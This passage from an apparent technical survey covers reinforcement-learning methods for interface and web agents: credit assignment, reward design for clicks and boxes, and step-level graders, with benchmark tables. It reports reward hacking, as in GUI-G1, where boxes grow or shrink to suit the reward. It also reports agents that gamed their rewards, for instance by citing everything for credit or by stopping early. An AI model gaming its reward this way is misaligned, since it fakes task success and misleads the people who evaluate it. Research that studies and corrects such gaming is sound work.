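HCAPO replaces the denominator with the average hindsight probability of all the actions in the run, which changes what the ratio measures. Opening the catalogue is almost certain with or without hindsight, so its true ratio is about 1. But HCAPO will give it extra credit in a run whose other actions are less predictable. A failed run also has a return of 0, which stays 0 when multiplied by any ratio, so the hindsight score cannot distinguish typing the right price from forgetting to save it.

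It still worked about as well as GiGPO. Each success rate in the table is an average over three training runs. Tan and colleagues took the GRPO and GiGPO figures from Feng and colleagues, and the ECPO figures come from Li and colleagues.

| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | WebShop, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 72.8% | 56.8% | 77.6% | 66.1% |
| GiGPO | 86.7% | 65.0% | 90.8% | 72.8% |
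| GiGPO without division by the standard deviation | 86.1% | 67.4% | 90.2% | 75.2% |
| HCAPO | 87.0% | 68.5% | 91.4% | 73.8% |
| ECPO | 92.7% | 71.9% | 91.9% | 74.7% |

At 7 billion parameters, the four methods with step-level credit perform too similarly to rank, but all do much better than GRPO. This is good evidence that much of GRPO's weakness on these tasks comes from how it divides credit. HCAPO also shortened the average WebShop run from about 7.8 steps to 5.8, and its hindsight calculation took 8.3% of the training time.

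Yin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Credit*, use a different form of hindsight for agents that do long web research. When such an agent's history grows too long, it writes a summary and cites the earlier turns that supplied important evidence. Training then checks these citations against the other runs in the group:

- If at least two successful runs cite similar turns and no failed run does, the turn gets the largest increase in credit.
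- If failed runs cite it as well, a successful run gets no extra credit for it.
- If at least two failed runs cite it and no successful run does, it gets a larger penalty.

Other cited turns in successful runs get a moderate increase. The check against other runs is meant to stop an agent from collecting extra credit by citing everything.

On BrowseComp-Plus, a test of multi-step questions that require searching, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 40.6% with Self-Credit and 27.7% with GRPO. A 32-billion-parameter model scored 47.0% and 33.3%. Part of the gain comes from the summaries, since Self-Credit led by only 8.5 and 10.1 points over a method that writes summaries but gives every turn equal credit. The test has only 83 questions, so each question is worth 1.2 points. Removing the penalty for repeated failures lowered the scores most, to 26.5% and 34.9%, and the smaller model learned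 to keep searching without committing to an answer.

### Do real screens repeat?

ALFWorld and WebShop describe their states in text, so two visits to the same page can produce identical strings. Screenshots of the same page, however, can differ because of a clock, a blinking cursor, a new advertisement or a slightly different scroll position. Feng and colleagues point out that GiGPO becomes GRPO if no states match, and they suggest approximate matching as a remedy. GiGPO worked with images in two small games, raising success in the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban from 67.1% to 81.0%, but those games always draw the same position the same way.

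False matches are a more serious problem than missing ones. If the shop's product page looks the same before and after saving, an algorithm that matches screenshots will treat the two as one state and compare clicking "Save" in one run with finishing in another. It may then rate finishing early as the better choice. Looser matching makes false matches more likely.

GiGPO can end up worse than GRPO. Yin and colleagues trained a small model for web research and tested it on GAIA, a set of questions that require browsing and tools. It scored 23.4% before training, 34.3% after GRPO and only 13.3% after GiGPO. On BrowseComp-Plus, GiGPO beat GRPO with the larger model but fell slightly behind with the smaller one, which learned to stop after an average of 6.7 turns and never opened a document containing the answer. The discount may have contributed by favouring short runs. These agents used search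 tools and did not click through screens, so the results are a reason for caution but do not directly test GiGPO on interface agents.

In an emulator or a self-hosted website, a developer can avoid much of this by matching the software's internal records and the page address instead of the pixels. Clicks need similar treatment, because two clicks on different parts of one button are the same action. Li and colleagues convert actions to a standard form before comparing them, but only in text environments. On a physical phone, where only the screenshot is available, hindsight methods are probably more suitable than methods that rely on recurring states.

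### Getting mixed results into every group

Better credit assignment does not help with a silent group. The simplest response is to drop such groups and sample others until the batch is full. A method called DAPO does this and also lets each update raise the probability of an unlikely action further than GRPO allows. Feng and colleagues tested it on WebShop with the 1.5-billion-parameter model. GRPO reached 56.8%, DAPO 66.1%, and GiGPO with both of DAPO's changes 75.0%. DAPO alone did about as well as GiGPO alone, and the gains from the two methods nearly add up, as one would expect if they fix different problems.

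Dropping groups wastes a lot of time when each run takes minutes in a real desktop. *ARPO* (Lu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) instead keeps a store of past successes for each task. If all eight runs in a group fail, it replaces one of them at random with a stored success. The stored success then gets an advantage of about +2.65 and each failure gets −0.38. In a test with 32 training tasks, GRPO raised success on those tasks from 43.8% to 68.8%, and adding replay raised it to 81.25%.

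Replay can only store a success once the model has had one, so Lu and colleagues also filtered the tasks. They ran the starting model 16 times on each of OSWorld's 369 tasks and kept the 128 that it completed at least once. In *WebAgent-R1*, Wei, Yao and colleagues (2025) train only on the agent's current behaviour, because old successes may not cover the situations it now gets into. They imagine an agent that has begun to log out of an account before it edits the profile. Runs from an earlier version that never logged out would not teach it to log back in.

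Where mixed results are rare, developers can also collect more runs. *Agent World Model in the Wild* (2026) describes a system that collects extra runs for each task and then selects a group containing both better and worse ones. Its reward includes partial credit from a checklist, but small models still often produced groups with no variation. Finer rewards therefore do not remove the need for this kind of selection.

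The tasks can change while the reward stays at one bit. *SCALECUA* (2026) presents a system in which language models write desktop tasks and the scripts that check them. The system measures how often the agent passes each task and can split a hard one into easier tasks, each with its own starting state and script. It produced more than 24,000 tasks, and nearly 3,000 were good enough for reinforcement learning. In the shop, one such task might start on the product page and only require the agent to change the price and save it. The agent would succeed often enough to learn, and no designer would have to decide how many points to give for opening the page.

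### Interface agents trained on success alone

WebAgent-R1 is the clearest example of training on the success signal alone. The agent reads the code of web pages instead of screenshots, a script gives a reward of 1 or 0 at the end of each attempt, and a version of GRPO trains the model on that reward. On the 165 test tasks of WebArena-Lite, which cover a forum, a shop, a map and other sites, a 3-billion-parameter model rose from 6.1% to 33.9% and an 8-billion-parameter model from 8.5% to 44.8%. Copying demonstrations had already brought both models to about 20%, so reinforcement learning contributed 14 and 24 points. The larger model also scored slightly higher than WebRL (42.4%), an earlier method that trains a separate model to judge outcomes.

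ARPO trains agents that work from screenshots. Its reward is also 1 or 0, apart from a penalty for output that the system cannot parse as an action. On OSWorld, ARPO raised a 7-billion-parameter model's success rate from 23.5% to 29.9%, compared with 26.0% for GRPO alone. The 128 training tasks came from the same benchmark, so the whole gain of about 24 tasks could have come from tasks the agent had practised. When Lu and colleagues trained on 32 of those tasks and tested on the other 96, success rose from 55.2% to 56.3%, a gain of one task.

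More recent work shows that the gains can carry over to new tasks. *CUA-Lite* (2026) reports using GRPO to train a 4-billion-parameter model, which had already learned from demonstrations, on tasks that a program can check. After training on 814 automatically generated office tasks, its score on 117 separate OSWorld tasks rose from 32.8 to 38.6. After training on 494 browser tasks, its success rate on 128 other browser tasks rose from 60.0% to 72.8%. A phone agent also improved, but its reward included partial credit.

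| Agent | Test | Before reinforcement learning | After | Test tasks separate from training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebAgent-R1, 3B | WebArena-Lite | 20.0% | 33.9% | Yes |
| WebAgent-R1, 8B | WebArena-Lite | 20.6% | 44.8% | Yes |
| ARPO, 7B | OSWorld | 23.5% | 29.9% | No |
| ARPO, 7B | 96 OSWorld tasks | 55.2% | 56.3% | Yes |
| CUA-Lite, 4B | OSWorld office tasks | 32.8 | 38.6 | Yes |
| CUA-Lite, 4B | Browser tasks | 60.0% | 72.8% | Yes |

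These experiments show that an interface agent can learn a good deal from the success signal alone if it starts with some competence. None of them trained the same agent on the same tasks with a finer reward, so they don't show whether the agent would have learned more from one.

These results suggest that the choice of tasks can determine whether training works at all. Before the successful desktop run, the *CUA-Lite* team tried the same algorithm on a different set of generated tasks and saw no improvement on the test. *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO in a Small Language and Vision-Language Model* (2026) reports a more controlled comparison on MiniWoB, a collection of miniature web tasks, with the reward and training recipe held fixed. A 4-billion-parameter agent gained 22 points on ten tasks where sampling its actions had worked better than always taking the most likely one. On eleven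 tasks the agent had already mastered, the best version gained 3.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval that included zero.

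## Splitting the reward for a single action

An agent can also train on single steps from recorded demonstrations, without attempting whole tasks. Each step of a recording becomes a training example containing the instruction, the screenshot, the earlier actions and the reference action, which is what the demonstrator did next. The agent proposes several actions for that screen, a program scores each against the reference, and GRPO compares the scores. Since each attempt is a single action, there is no credit to divide among steps.

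### Format, type, position and text

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GUI-R1*, give each proposed action the reward

$$R = \alpha R_{\text{format}} + \beta\,(R_{\text{type}} + R_{\text{point}} + R_{\text{text}}),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights and each component is 1 or 0:

- $R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the output has its reasoning and answer in the required tags.
- $R_{\text{type}}$ is 1 if the action type matches the reference.
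- $R_{\text{point}}$ is 1 if the click falls inside the box around the target element.
- $R_{\text{text}}$ is 1 if the entered text has an F1 score above 0.5. This score is the harmonic mean of two shares: how much of the entered text occurs in the reference, and how much of the reference the agent entered.

Lu, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *UI-R1*, simply add up format, type and position, with no term for text.

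Both teams trained on few examples. Luo and colleagues started from about 14 million candidates, had a model answer each one ten times, and dropped those it always got right or always got wrong. They trained on 3,000 of the rest. Their 3-billion-parameter model then scored 80.1% on ScreenSpot, which tests finding the element that an instruction describes, compared with 63.6% when the same model was trained to copy those 3,000 examples. UI-R1 used only 136 examples, all from phones, yet its accuracy on web and desktop screenshots rose by 9 to 30 points, depending on the kind of target. Scored attempts can evidently teach a model more than copying does. Showing whether splitting the score contributed would take a comparison with a single all-or-nothing score per action.

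### Partial credit for a near miss

At action 8 of the price change, the agent should click the price field. If it clicks the field below, UI-R1's formula gives it 1 for the format, 1 for the type and 0 for the position, for a total of 2 out of 3. If it scrolls instead, it gets 1. An all-or-nothing score would be 0 in both cases.

Suppose that six of eight attempts click the wrong field and two scroll. An all-or-nothing score gives all eight zero, so the group provides no training signal. The split reward gives each wrong click an advantage of +0.58 and each scroll −1.73, so the agent learns to click on this screen. But GRPO applies the advantage to the whole answer, including the coordinates, which also makes clicking the wrong field more likely. Even if one of the six clicks had hit the price field, the other five would still get +0.21 each. Partial credit gets training started, but the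 agent needs enough correct clicks in its groups to unlearn the wrong position later.

The text score has a different weakness. If the agent types 1999 instead of 19.99, an F1 score that counts whole words gives 0, but one that counts characters gives 0.89 because only the decimal point is missing. A score of 0.89 is above the threshold, so a price a hundred times too high would earn full credit. A tolerant text score is better suited to search queries, where a missing word may not matter, than to prices, dates or passwords.

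### Grading clicks by distance

The inside-the-box test scores a click one pixel outside the target the same as a click on the other side of the screen. It also scores all hits the same, although a click near the edge leaves less room for error. Several designers therefore use a graded reward that depends on the click's position.

Lian, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *UI-AGILE*, grade only the hits. For a target with centre $(c_x, c_y)$, width $w$ and height $h$, a click at $(x, y)$ inside the box gets

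$$R = 1 + \exp(-C d^2), \qquad d = \max\!\Big(\frac{|x-c_x|}{w/2},\, \frac{|y-c_y|}{h/2}\Big),$$

and any other click gets 0. The distance $d$ is 0 at the centre and 1 at the edge, and $C$ controls how fast the reward falls.

Tang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *GUI-G²*, give credit everywhere on the screen, using a Gaussian (bell-shaped) function around the target's centre:

$$R_{\text{point}} = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{2}\Big[\frac{(x-c_x)^2}{\sigma_x^2} + \frac{(y-c_y)^2}{\sigma_y^2}\Big]\Big), \qquad \sigma_x = \frac{w}{2}, \quad \sigma_y = \frac{h}{2}.$$

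The spread grows with the target's size, so a ten-pixel miss lowers the reward more on a small icon than on a large panel. *HiconAgent* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler rule, in which the reward is 1 minus the distance between the agent's click and the recorded one.

For a price field 200 pixels wide and 40 high, with the next field 60 pixels further down, the table below compares the three position rewards, with $C$ set to 1 for illustration.

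| Click | Inside the box | UI-AGILE | GUI-G² point reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the price field | 1 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Corner of the price field, just inside | 1 | 1.37 | 0.37 |
| 5 pixels below the middle of the field's lower edge | 0 | 0 | 0.46 |
| Centre of the next field | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |

The Gaussian reward gives the miss in the third row a higher score than the hit in the second. UI-AGILE's formula never scores a miss above a hit, but it cannot rank the misses in a group with no hits. Lian and colleagues estimate that 19% to 38% of their training samples would have had no hit in the first pass through the data. For those samples, their system crops the screenshot around the target and lets the agent try again.

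GUI-G² has a further term because its agent outputs a box, not a point, and clicks the centre of that box. The system represents the predicted box and the target as two Gaussian distributions, $\mathcal{N}_p$ and $\mathcal{N}_t$, and measures their overlap:

$$R_{\text{coverage}} = \int \sqrt{\mathcal{N}_p(\mathbf{z})\,\mathcal{N}_t(\mathbf{z})}\; d\mathbf{z}.$$

This score is 1 for identical boxes and falls as their centres move apart or their sizes diverge. It does not correct the ranking in the table, since with a predicted box of the right size, the hit in the corner gets 0.78 and the miss gets 0.82.

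### Does the finer position reward help?

Tang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with different rewards and tested it on ScreenSpot-v2, a corrected version of ScreenSpot. A prediction counts as correct if its centre falls inside the target's box.

| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 88.8% |
| 1 if the predicted box overlaps the target enough | 85.8% |
| 1 if the centre is inside the target | 87.4% |
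| Both of these binary rewards | 86.5% |
| Gaussian rewards, but only inside the target | 88.4% |
| Gaussian rewards everywhere | 93.3% |

The graded reward beat the best binary one by 5.9 points, but nearly all of that advantage disappeared when near misses received no reward. This suggests rewarding near misses matters more than adding a bonus for hitting the centre.

However, all three binary rewards left the model slightly worse than before training. Binary rewards usually do better. *Right Click, Wrong Box* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) used one to raise a 3-billion-parameter model from 75.0% to 80.5% on the same test. Part of the 5.9 points may therefore reflect a baseline that trained badly.

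Two other teams saw no such advantage. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MAI-UI Technical Report*, state that dense rewards performed about as well as the inside-the-box test, which they kept because it was simpler. They give no figures. Kang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *GuirlVG*, compared four rewards on the original ScreenSpot:

| Agent outputs | Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A point | 1 if inside the target | 83.4% |
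| A point | 1 if within 80 pixels of the target's centre | 82.7% |
| A box | Overlap with the target, from 0 to 1 | 81.6% |
| A box | 1 if the overlap is above 0.5 | 79.9% |

The binary inside-the-box test performed best, but Kang and colleagues did not try a graded reward when the agent output points. When the agent output boxes, the graded reward beat the binary one, as it did in GUI-G².

The type of output may thus explain part of the disagreement. An agent that predicts a box must get four coordinates right, and a binary overlap test gives it little guidance until all four are roughly correct. An agent that predicts a point must get only two right, and testing whether the point falls inside the target's box checks exactly what a click requires. The starting model may also matter. MAI-UI's models had already learned to locate elements from labelled examples before reinforcement learning,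 so they probably had fewer near misses to learn from. But this would not explain the result for GUI-G², whose starting model was already right on almost nine targets in ten.

Target size could also play a part, since precision matters more when targets are tiny. Lian and colleagues found that their graded reward improved accuracy by 10% on ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests professional software at high resolution, but only slightly on ScreenSpot-v2. The 10% is probably relative, like their other percentages, which would make the gain three or four percentage points.

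These experiments leave the question open because other training choices have effects of the same size. GuirlVG raised accuracy from 83.4% to 87.4% by weakening the penalty for moving away from the reference model and scaling that penalty with the reward. Increasing the group size from six to eight then lowered accuracy to 83.9%. A developer who tunes these settings for one reward and reuses them for another can easily produce a gap of several points between the two.

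More components can also make training worse. *Iterative Visual Thinking and the Self-Correction Mirage in VLM Grounding* (2026) describes a model that locates objects in ordinary images. In early experiments, a reward with six components and 15 adjustable parameters made GRPO unstable, partly because the components cancelled each other out. Training was stable when the reward measured overlap with the target and added a small bonus for format.

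### Boxes that grow or shrink to suit the reward

A reward for boxes can distort their size. Zhou, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *GUI-G1*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model separately with each of two rewards. When the reward checked only whether the centre of the box hit the target, the boxes shrank, and accuracy rose while overlap eventually fell. Rewarding overlap with the target made the boxes grow, and it raised overlap but lowered accuracy.

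The overlap here is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Although a perfect match scores highest, IoU favours boxes that are too large when the agent is uncertain of the target's position, because a larger box is more likely to overlap the target. Suppose the agent's box has the right width but its centre is 40 pixels too low. If the box is 40 pixels high, like the price field, it only touches the field and gets an IoU of 0. If it is 120 pixels high, it covers the whole field and gets an IoU of one third. In both cases, the click lands at the box's centre, 20 pixels below the field.

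Zhou and colleagues call both effects reward hacking, but only the growing boxes harm an agent that just needs to click. To control the size, they add a third reward that compares the edges of the two boxes:

$$R_{\text{box}} = \frac{4}{\sum_{k=1}^{4} \frac{1}{1-\delta_k}},$$

where $\delta_k$ is the error in one edge as a fraction of the screen's width or height. With this term, both accuracy and overlap improved further. It cannot work alone, because it barely distinguishes good boxes from bad ones. If every edge is off by a tenth of the screen, which is enough to miss most buttons, the reward is still 0.9. A model trained on this term alone failed even to learn the output format.

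An agent that outputs points avoids the problem, but boxes are still useful if the system needs them for something else. For example, *GUI-C²* (2026) uses a predicted box to help refine the click, and sums rewards for the click, the overlap and the format.

### When a zero hides a valid action

All these rewards count only the recorded action as correct. In the price change, the demonstrator found the product by clicking the search box, but scrolling through the product list might have worked too. The agent would get no credit for the type or position of that scroll, and GRPO would make the scroll less likely. *GUI-Libra* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls such rewards partially verifiable, because a match shows that the action was right but a mismatch does not show that it was wrong.

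GUI-Libra's remedy is to train more cautiously. It scales negative advantages according to how often the group succeeds, so that a possibly valid alternative is penalized less. It also keeps the penalty for moving away from the reference model, which GUI-G1 leaves out. Neither measure distinguishes valid alternatives from mistakes, which requires either a model that judges steps without a reference action or a test of what the action does.

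Yuan and colleagues chose the second approach for clicks, counting a click as correct if it has the same outcome as a click on the annotated target. Their program opens a page in a browser, clicks a point and records the first outcome that applies from a fixed list: opening another page, opening a new window, sending data to the server, showing a dialog, changing the visible page, or doing nothing. It intercepts navigation and any request that could change the server's data, so every click starts from the same state. The program made about 1,000 clicks on each of 94 pages of Gitea, a site for hosting code, and about 700 on each page of Oscar, an online shop.

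Many elements had equivalents. In the shop, both the picture and the title of a product open its page, and clicking a label can select the field beside it. On Gitea, a user's name and picture often lead to the same profile. The annotated box was incomplete for 17.7% of working targets on Gitea and 31.2% in the shop, mostly because of these equivalents.

The researchers then executed the clicks of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Of the clicks that missed the annotated box, about one in five on Gitea and one in three in the shop had the intended outcome. Counting them as correct raised each model's accuracy by about two points. The original instructions quoted the text on the target, which might have made duplicates unusually common, so the researchers also had a language model rewrite them as natural requests. With the rewritten instructions, the shares were 14.3% on Gitea and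 34.8% in the shop.

ScreenSpot-v2 consists of still images, so clicking on them produces no outcome to observe. The researchers judged 360 rejected clicks by eye without knowing which model had made them. On web screenshots, 14.4% of these clicks were correct, compared with about 1% on phone and desktop screenshots, where a function usually has only one button.

### Correcting the reward changed little

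If the reward wrongly rejects so many clicks, correcting it should help training. Yuan and colleagues tested this with a 3-billion-parameter model and 1,589 examples from Gitea, 313 of which had at least one equivalent element. They compared rewarding only clicks in the annotated box with rewarding clicks in the box of any equivalent element, and also tried GUI-Libra's method. They averaged each result for a trained model over three training runs.

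| Reward | Gitea, new layouts | Oscar shop | ScreenSpot-v2 | Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 78.4% | 91.0% | 75.0% | 83.7% |
| Annotated box only | 85.2% | 89.6% | 80.5% | 86.5% |
| Any equivalent element | 85.0% | 89.7% | 80.4% | 86.7% |
| GUI-Libra | 84.8% | 90.0% | 80.9% | 86.7% |

The first two columns score clicks by their outcome, and the last two use the annotated box. Mind2Web consists of recorded steps on real websites. The corrected reward made no consistent difference on any test.

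The correction could improve this model only a little. On new Gitea pages where several elements matched the instruction and did the same thing, the model achieved the right outcome 92% of the time before training and every time after training with any of the three rewards. The annotated box was in effect a random choice among equivalent elements, so the wrong penalties mostly averaged out.

That may not hold for multi-step tasks, which GUI-Libra mainly addresses. A demonstrator who always uses the search box would create a consistent bias against scrolling through the list. The experiment shows that duplicate buttons do little harm to training for single clicks, but it provides much less evidence about alternative routes through a task.

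The repeated runs also show how easily chance can decide such comparisons. Changing only the random seed used in training changed accuracy on ScreenSpot-v2 by up to 2.6 points. The corrected reward was significantly better than the ordinary one with one seed and significantly worse with another. Yuan and colleagues examined 29 recent papers and found a median gap of 1.15 points between a new model and the strongest earlier model of its size. None of the papers reported how much ScreenSpot-v2 results varied between runs.

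By this standard, the 0.7-point difference between GuirlVG's two rewards for predicted points means little. The 5.9-point gap in GUI-G² is too large to dismiss as ordinary seed variation, but it could still come from a badly tuned baseline, which repeated runs would not rule out.

### Good steps and finished tasks

A high score on single actions does not mean that an agent can finish a task. In *GUI-R1* and *HiconAgent*, "success rate" is the share of steps on which the agent's action matches the recorded one. HiconAgent's 3-billion-parameter model scores 50.1% on GUI-Odyssey, a set of long phone tasks. If errors were independent and any error made the task fail, an agent that got half its steps right would finish a twelve-step task about once in 4,000 attempts. The true rate could be much higher, partly because some actions that differ from the recording are also valid.

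The score can also overstate the agent's ability, because each recorded example shows the screen that followed the demonstrator's correct actions, even if the agent would have done something else. An agent that typed the price into the wrong field would see the right field filled in at the next step.

Rewarding accurate clicks can favour habits that make an agent worse at choosing actions. In GUI-G², a model that reasoned before answering scored 88.7% on ScreenSpot-v2, compared with 93.3% for one that answered directly. Lian and colleagues also found that omitting reasoning made clicks slightly more accurate but made their agent much worse at choosing the next action in phone tasks. They settled on rewarding short reasoning when the example only asks the agent to locate an element, and they set no length limit for other actions.

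MAI-UI (Zhou et al.) warns that agents trained on fixed recordings often overfit to particular interfaces and struggle with unfamiliar ones. It uses the inside-the-box reward to teach models to locate elements, then trains them separately on whole tasks in live phone environments. Raising the limit on those runs from 15 steps to 50 improved performance by 4.3 points, which a reward for isolated clicks could not have measured.

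## Scoring every step with a model

A reference action shows one way to take a step, and it exists only for screens the demonstrator visited. An agent that practises on live software needs a grader that can judge any action on any screen. Many developers use a process reward model, usually a vision-language model that reads the task and the screenshots and scores each step.

These graders take different inputs. Some evaluate an action from the current screen alone, before the agent carries it out. Others compare the screens before and after the action, and the most thorough use the whole run after it ends. Most return good or bad, but some choose from several labels, which a program converts to a number. Some graders are trained on labelled steps, while others are only given written instructions.

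### Three meanings of a step score

A high step score can mean that the software did what the agent intended, that the action was useful for the task, or that the action raised the chance of success. These three can differ in the price change example. The table's last column uses the chances of success calculated earlier from the eight attempts, except for the detour to "Settings", which is an added example.

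| Action | Executed correctly? | Useful? | Change in the chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the catalogue | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| Edit the price | Yes | Yes | +17 points |
| Open "Settings" and look for prices there | Yes | No | Near 0 if the agent goes back |
| Finish without saving | Yes | No | −67 points |

Correct execution is the easiest to judge, because the next screenshot usually shows it, but an agent can perfectly execute a long series of pointless clicks. A usefulness score gives no credit for those clicks, but it gives the same credit for opening the catalogue, which every run did anyway, as for editing the price. It also does not distinguish a harmless detour from a mistake that ends the run.

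The change in the chance of success is the action's advantage, and this step reward has the best theoretical basis. Jia and colleagues' theorem, described earlier, shows that using advantages as step rewards does not change the best policy. Over a run, the changes also add up to the result minus the initial chance of success, so an agent cannot raise its total reward by repeating actions that only look useful.

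*Rewarding Progress* (2024) argues for this measure in language-model reasoning, but uses the chance that a separate model, called the prover, would succeed if it continued from each point. The policy gradient already estimates the agent's own advantages from outcomes, so knowing them exactly would reduce noise without changing the average update. A separate prover can reward a promising step that the agent does not yet know how to follow up. Even a prover weaker than the agent can help.

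Live software can rarely return to an earlier state, so graders for interfaces usually have to guess an action's advantage. *RLAnything* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used an 8-billion-parameter model to judge each step's quality and its likely effect on the outcome. The model's judgements of step quality matched a stronger model's 86.0% of the time, but it predicted the outcome correctly only 55.2% of the time. Even a perfect grader would often be wrong about the outcome, because a good step can precede a later mistake. Still, a grader that recognises sensible actions may be poor at identifying which ones decide the result.

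### Step labels from people

In *GUI-Shepherd*, Chen, Ji and colleagues (2025) trained a grader on 52,000 steps from phone tasks. Half the steps came from agents' runs in AndroidWorld and half from AndroidControl, a collection of recorded phone tasks with more varied apps. Human annotators labeled each action by whether it helped or hindered the task, and the language model GPT-4o wrote an explanation for each label. The grader is a copy of the 7-billion-parameter agent UI-TARS-1.5, trained to produce an explanation followed by a verdict. It judges an action from the instruction and the screenshot before the action, without seeing what the action does.

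The researchers then trained the same agent with PPO. The reward for each step is a weighted sum of the grader's verdict and a score for correct format, with no reward for completing the task. PPO's critic, $V$, estimates how much reward usually follows from each screen, and the advantage of an action is

$$\hat A_t = \sum_{k=0}^{T-t-1} (\gamma\lambda)^k \big[r_{t+k} + \gamma V(s_{t+k+1}) - V(s_{t+k})\big].$$

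Each bracket measures how much better a step turned out than the critic predicted. The constant $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, controls how far back credit extends, so an early click can get credit for leading to screens where later actions score well.

The agent's success rate on AndroidWorld's 116 tasks rose from 32.8% to 40.5%. PPO with a reward only for success reached 37.0%, as did ARPO, the replay method described earlier. The agent trained with the step grader therefore completed about four more tasks than either. But the step grader also used 52,000 human judgements, half of them from AndroidWorld itself, that the other two methods did not have. The result is evidence that good step labels help, but it does not isolate the effect of more frequent rewards.

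Chen and colleagues also tested how much label quality matters. They let the untrained agent propose three actions at each step and had the grader pick one.

| Source of the labels | Accuracy of the labels | Accuracy of the grader | Success on AndroidWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| No grader | – | – | 32.8% |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 86% | 86.3% | 33.6% |
| GPT-4o, improved prompt | 92% | 89.7% | 34.4% |
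| People | 98% | 94.9% | 36.2% |

Better labels gave better results each time, but the last column amounts to gains of only one, two and four tasks.

On single steps from AndroidControl, training with the grader's verdicts worked almost as well as training with reference actions. GRPO raised the share of actions of the right type from 77.5% to 79.3% with the grader and to 79.6% with reference actions. Training with the grader took 375 updates, however, compared with 200 for reference actions.

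### Learning from failed runs

Many screens in a failed run may be worth practising on, even though the agent's actions there are not reliable enough to copy. *PRO-CUA* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a step grader to learn from these screens. In each of ten rounds, the agent attempts 256 web tasks, and the system stores the screens from every run in which the agent gave an answer, right or wrong. Training then continues without the browser. The agent proposes several new actions for each stored screen, the grader marks each one 1 or 0, and GRPO compares them.

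All the actions in a group respond to the same screen and history, so this method gets the same-state comparisons that GiGPO can make only when states recur. But the system never executes the proposed actions, so the grader has to predict what they would do. A mark on the screenshot shows the grader where each click would land.

The researchers compared this with two methods that learn only from the agent's successful runs. One imitates those runs, and the other uses their actions as references for a step reward. The table gives success rates, as judged by GPT-5, on three tests that use live websites.

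| Test and model size | Before training | Imitation | Reference actions | PRO-CUA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, 4B | 27.5% | 29.7% | 34.7% | 42.4% |
| WebVoyager, 8B | 25.6% | 31.8% | 33.8% | 43.2% |
| Mind2Web-Live, 4B | 18.1% | 26.4% | 27.8% | 34.7% |
| Mind2Web-Live, 8B | 20.8% | 23.6% | 25.0% | 30.6% |
| Online-Mind2Web, 4B | 16.7% | 23.7% | 29.9% | 28.8% |
| Online-Mind2Web, 8B | 12.2% | 26.9% | 26.2% | 28.2% |

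PRO-CUA did best in five of the six comparisons. Its lead was largest on WebVoyager, which most resembles the training tasks.

Much of this lead probably comes from the additional screens. When He and colleagues trained the smaller agent only on screens from successful runs, it reached 36.6% on WebVoyager with a 4-billion-parameter grader and 36.8% with GPT-5-mini. With reference actions on the same screens, it reached 34.7%, so the lead shrank from 7.7 points to about 2.

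The two graders worked equally well even though GPT-5-mini approved about half of the actions and the smaller model over 70%. GRPO subtracts the group's average grade from each action's grade, so a lenient grader does little harm if it still rejects some of the worse actions. If it approves every action in a group, that group provides no training signal. None of the baselines applied reinforcement learning to whole runs, so the experiment does not show whether step grades work better than a single success signal.

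### Adding step scores to the outcome

Other systems add step scores to the success signal. In the ClawGUI system, Tang and colleagues used a grader with 72 billion parameters to train a phone agent with 2 billion. The agent's success rate on 117 tasks from the MobileWorld benchmark rose from 11.1% to 17.1% with step scores and to 14.5% with the outcome alone, a difference of three tasks. The two versions also used different algorithms, GiGPO with step scores and GRPO without. GiGPO can improve credit assignment on its own, so the comparison does not show how much the step scores contributed.

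RLAnything gives step $t$ the reward

$$R_t = O + \frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} S_{t,j},$$

where $O$ is +1 for a successful run and −1 for a failed one, and each $S_{t,j}$ is one of the grader's $m$ verdicts on the step, also +1 or −1. The researchers used three verdicts and set the weight $\lambda$ to 1. If all three approve of a step in a failed run, its reward is $-1 + 1 = 0$. A step in a successful run also gets 0 if all three reject it. The verdicts can thus close the gap between success and failure but never reverse it.

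To compute advantages, the algorithm compares each step's reward with the rewards at the same step number in other runs of the task. This is simple, but it can compare actions that serve different purposes. The fifth action may be pressing Enter in one run and part of a detour in another.

The grader also learns during training. It receives a reward of $R_t \times S_{t,j}$ for each verdict, so its reward is highest when its verdicts agree with each other and with the outcome. This should make its scores better predictors of success. When the training tasks also adapted to the agent's ability, the grader's accuracy rose from 55.2% to 60.4% in predicting outcomes and from 86.0% to 91.3% in judging step quality.

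| What adapts during training | 230 OSWorld training tasks | 139 tasks from other categories |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (untrained agent) | 40.4% | 16.1% |
| Agent | 48.3% | 19.8% |
| Agent and grader | 49.6% | 20.0% |
| Agent, grader and tasks | 52.1% | 21.3% |

Training the grader added 1.3 points on the practised tasks and almost nothing on the others. Wang and colleagues also report that the combined reward and the trained grader's step scores alone each led to better results than the outcome reward alone.

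*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same combination of rewards, with a grader that judges each action after seeing the next screen. An 8-billion-parameter interface agent trained this way scored 33% on OSWorld tasks that it had trained on, compared with 31% when trained with the outcome reward alone. The gain was larger, from 19% to 25%, for a model that used tools to solve competition mathematics problems.

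A method can score every step and still give every step the same credit. *SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) averages the step scores and adds twice the average to a score for the whole run. GRPO then gives every action in the run the same advantage, so this is in effect a more detailed outcome reward. Across two models and three groups of OSWorld applications, training with this reward led to a success rate on test tasks 3.3 points higher than training with the benchmark's own scripts, with a standard error of 1.15 points, but the scripts led to higher success on the training tasks.

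### When an action's value shows only later

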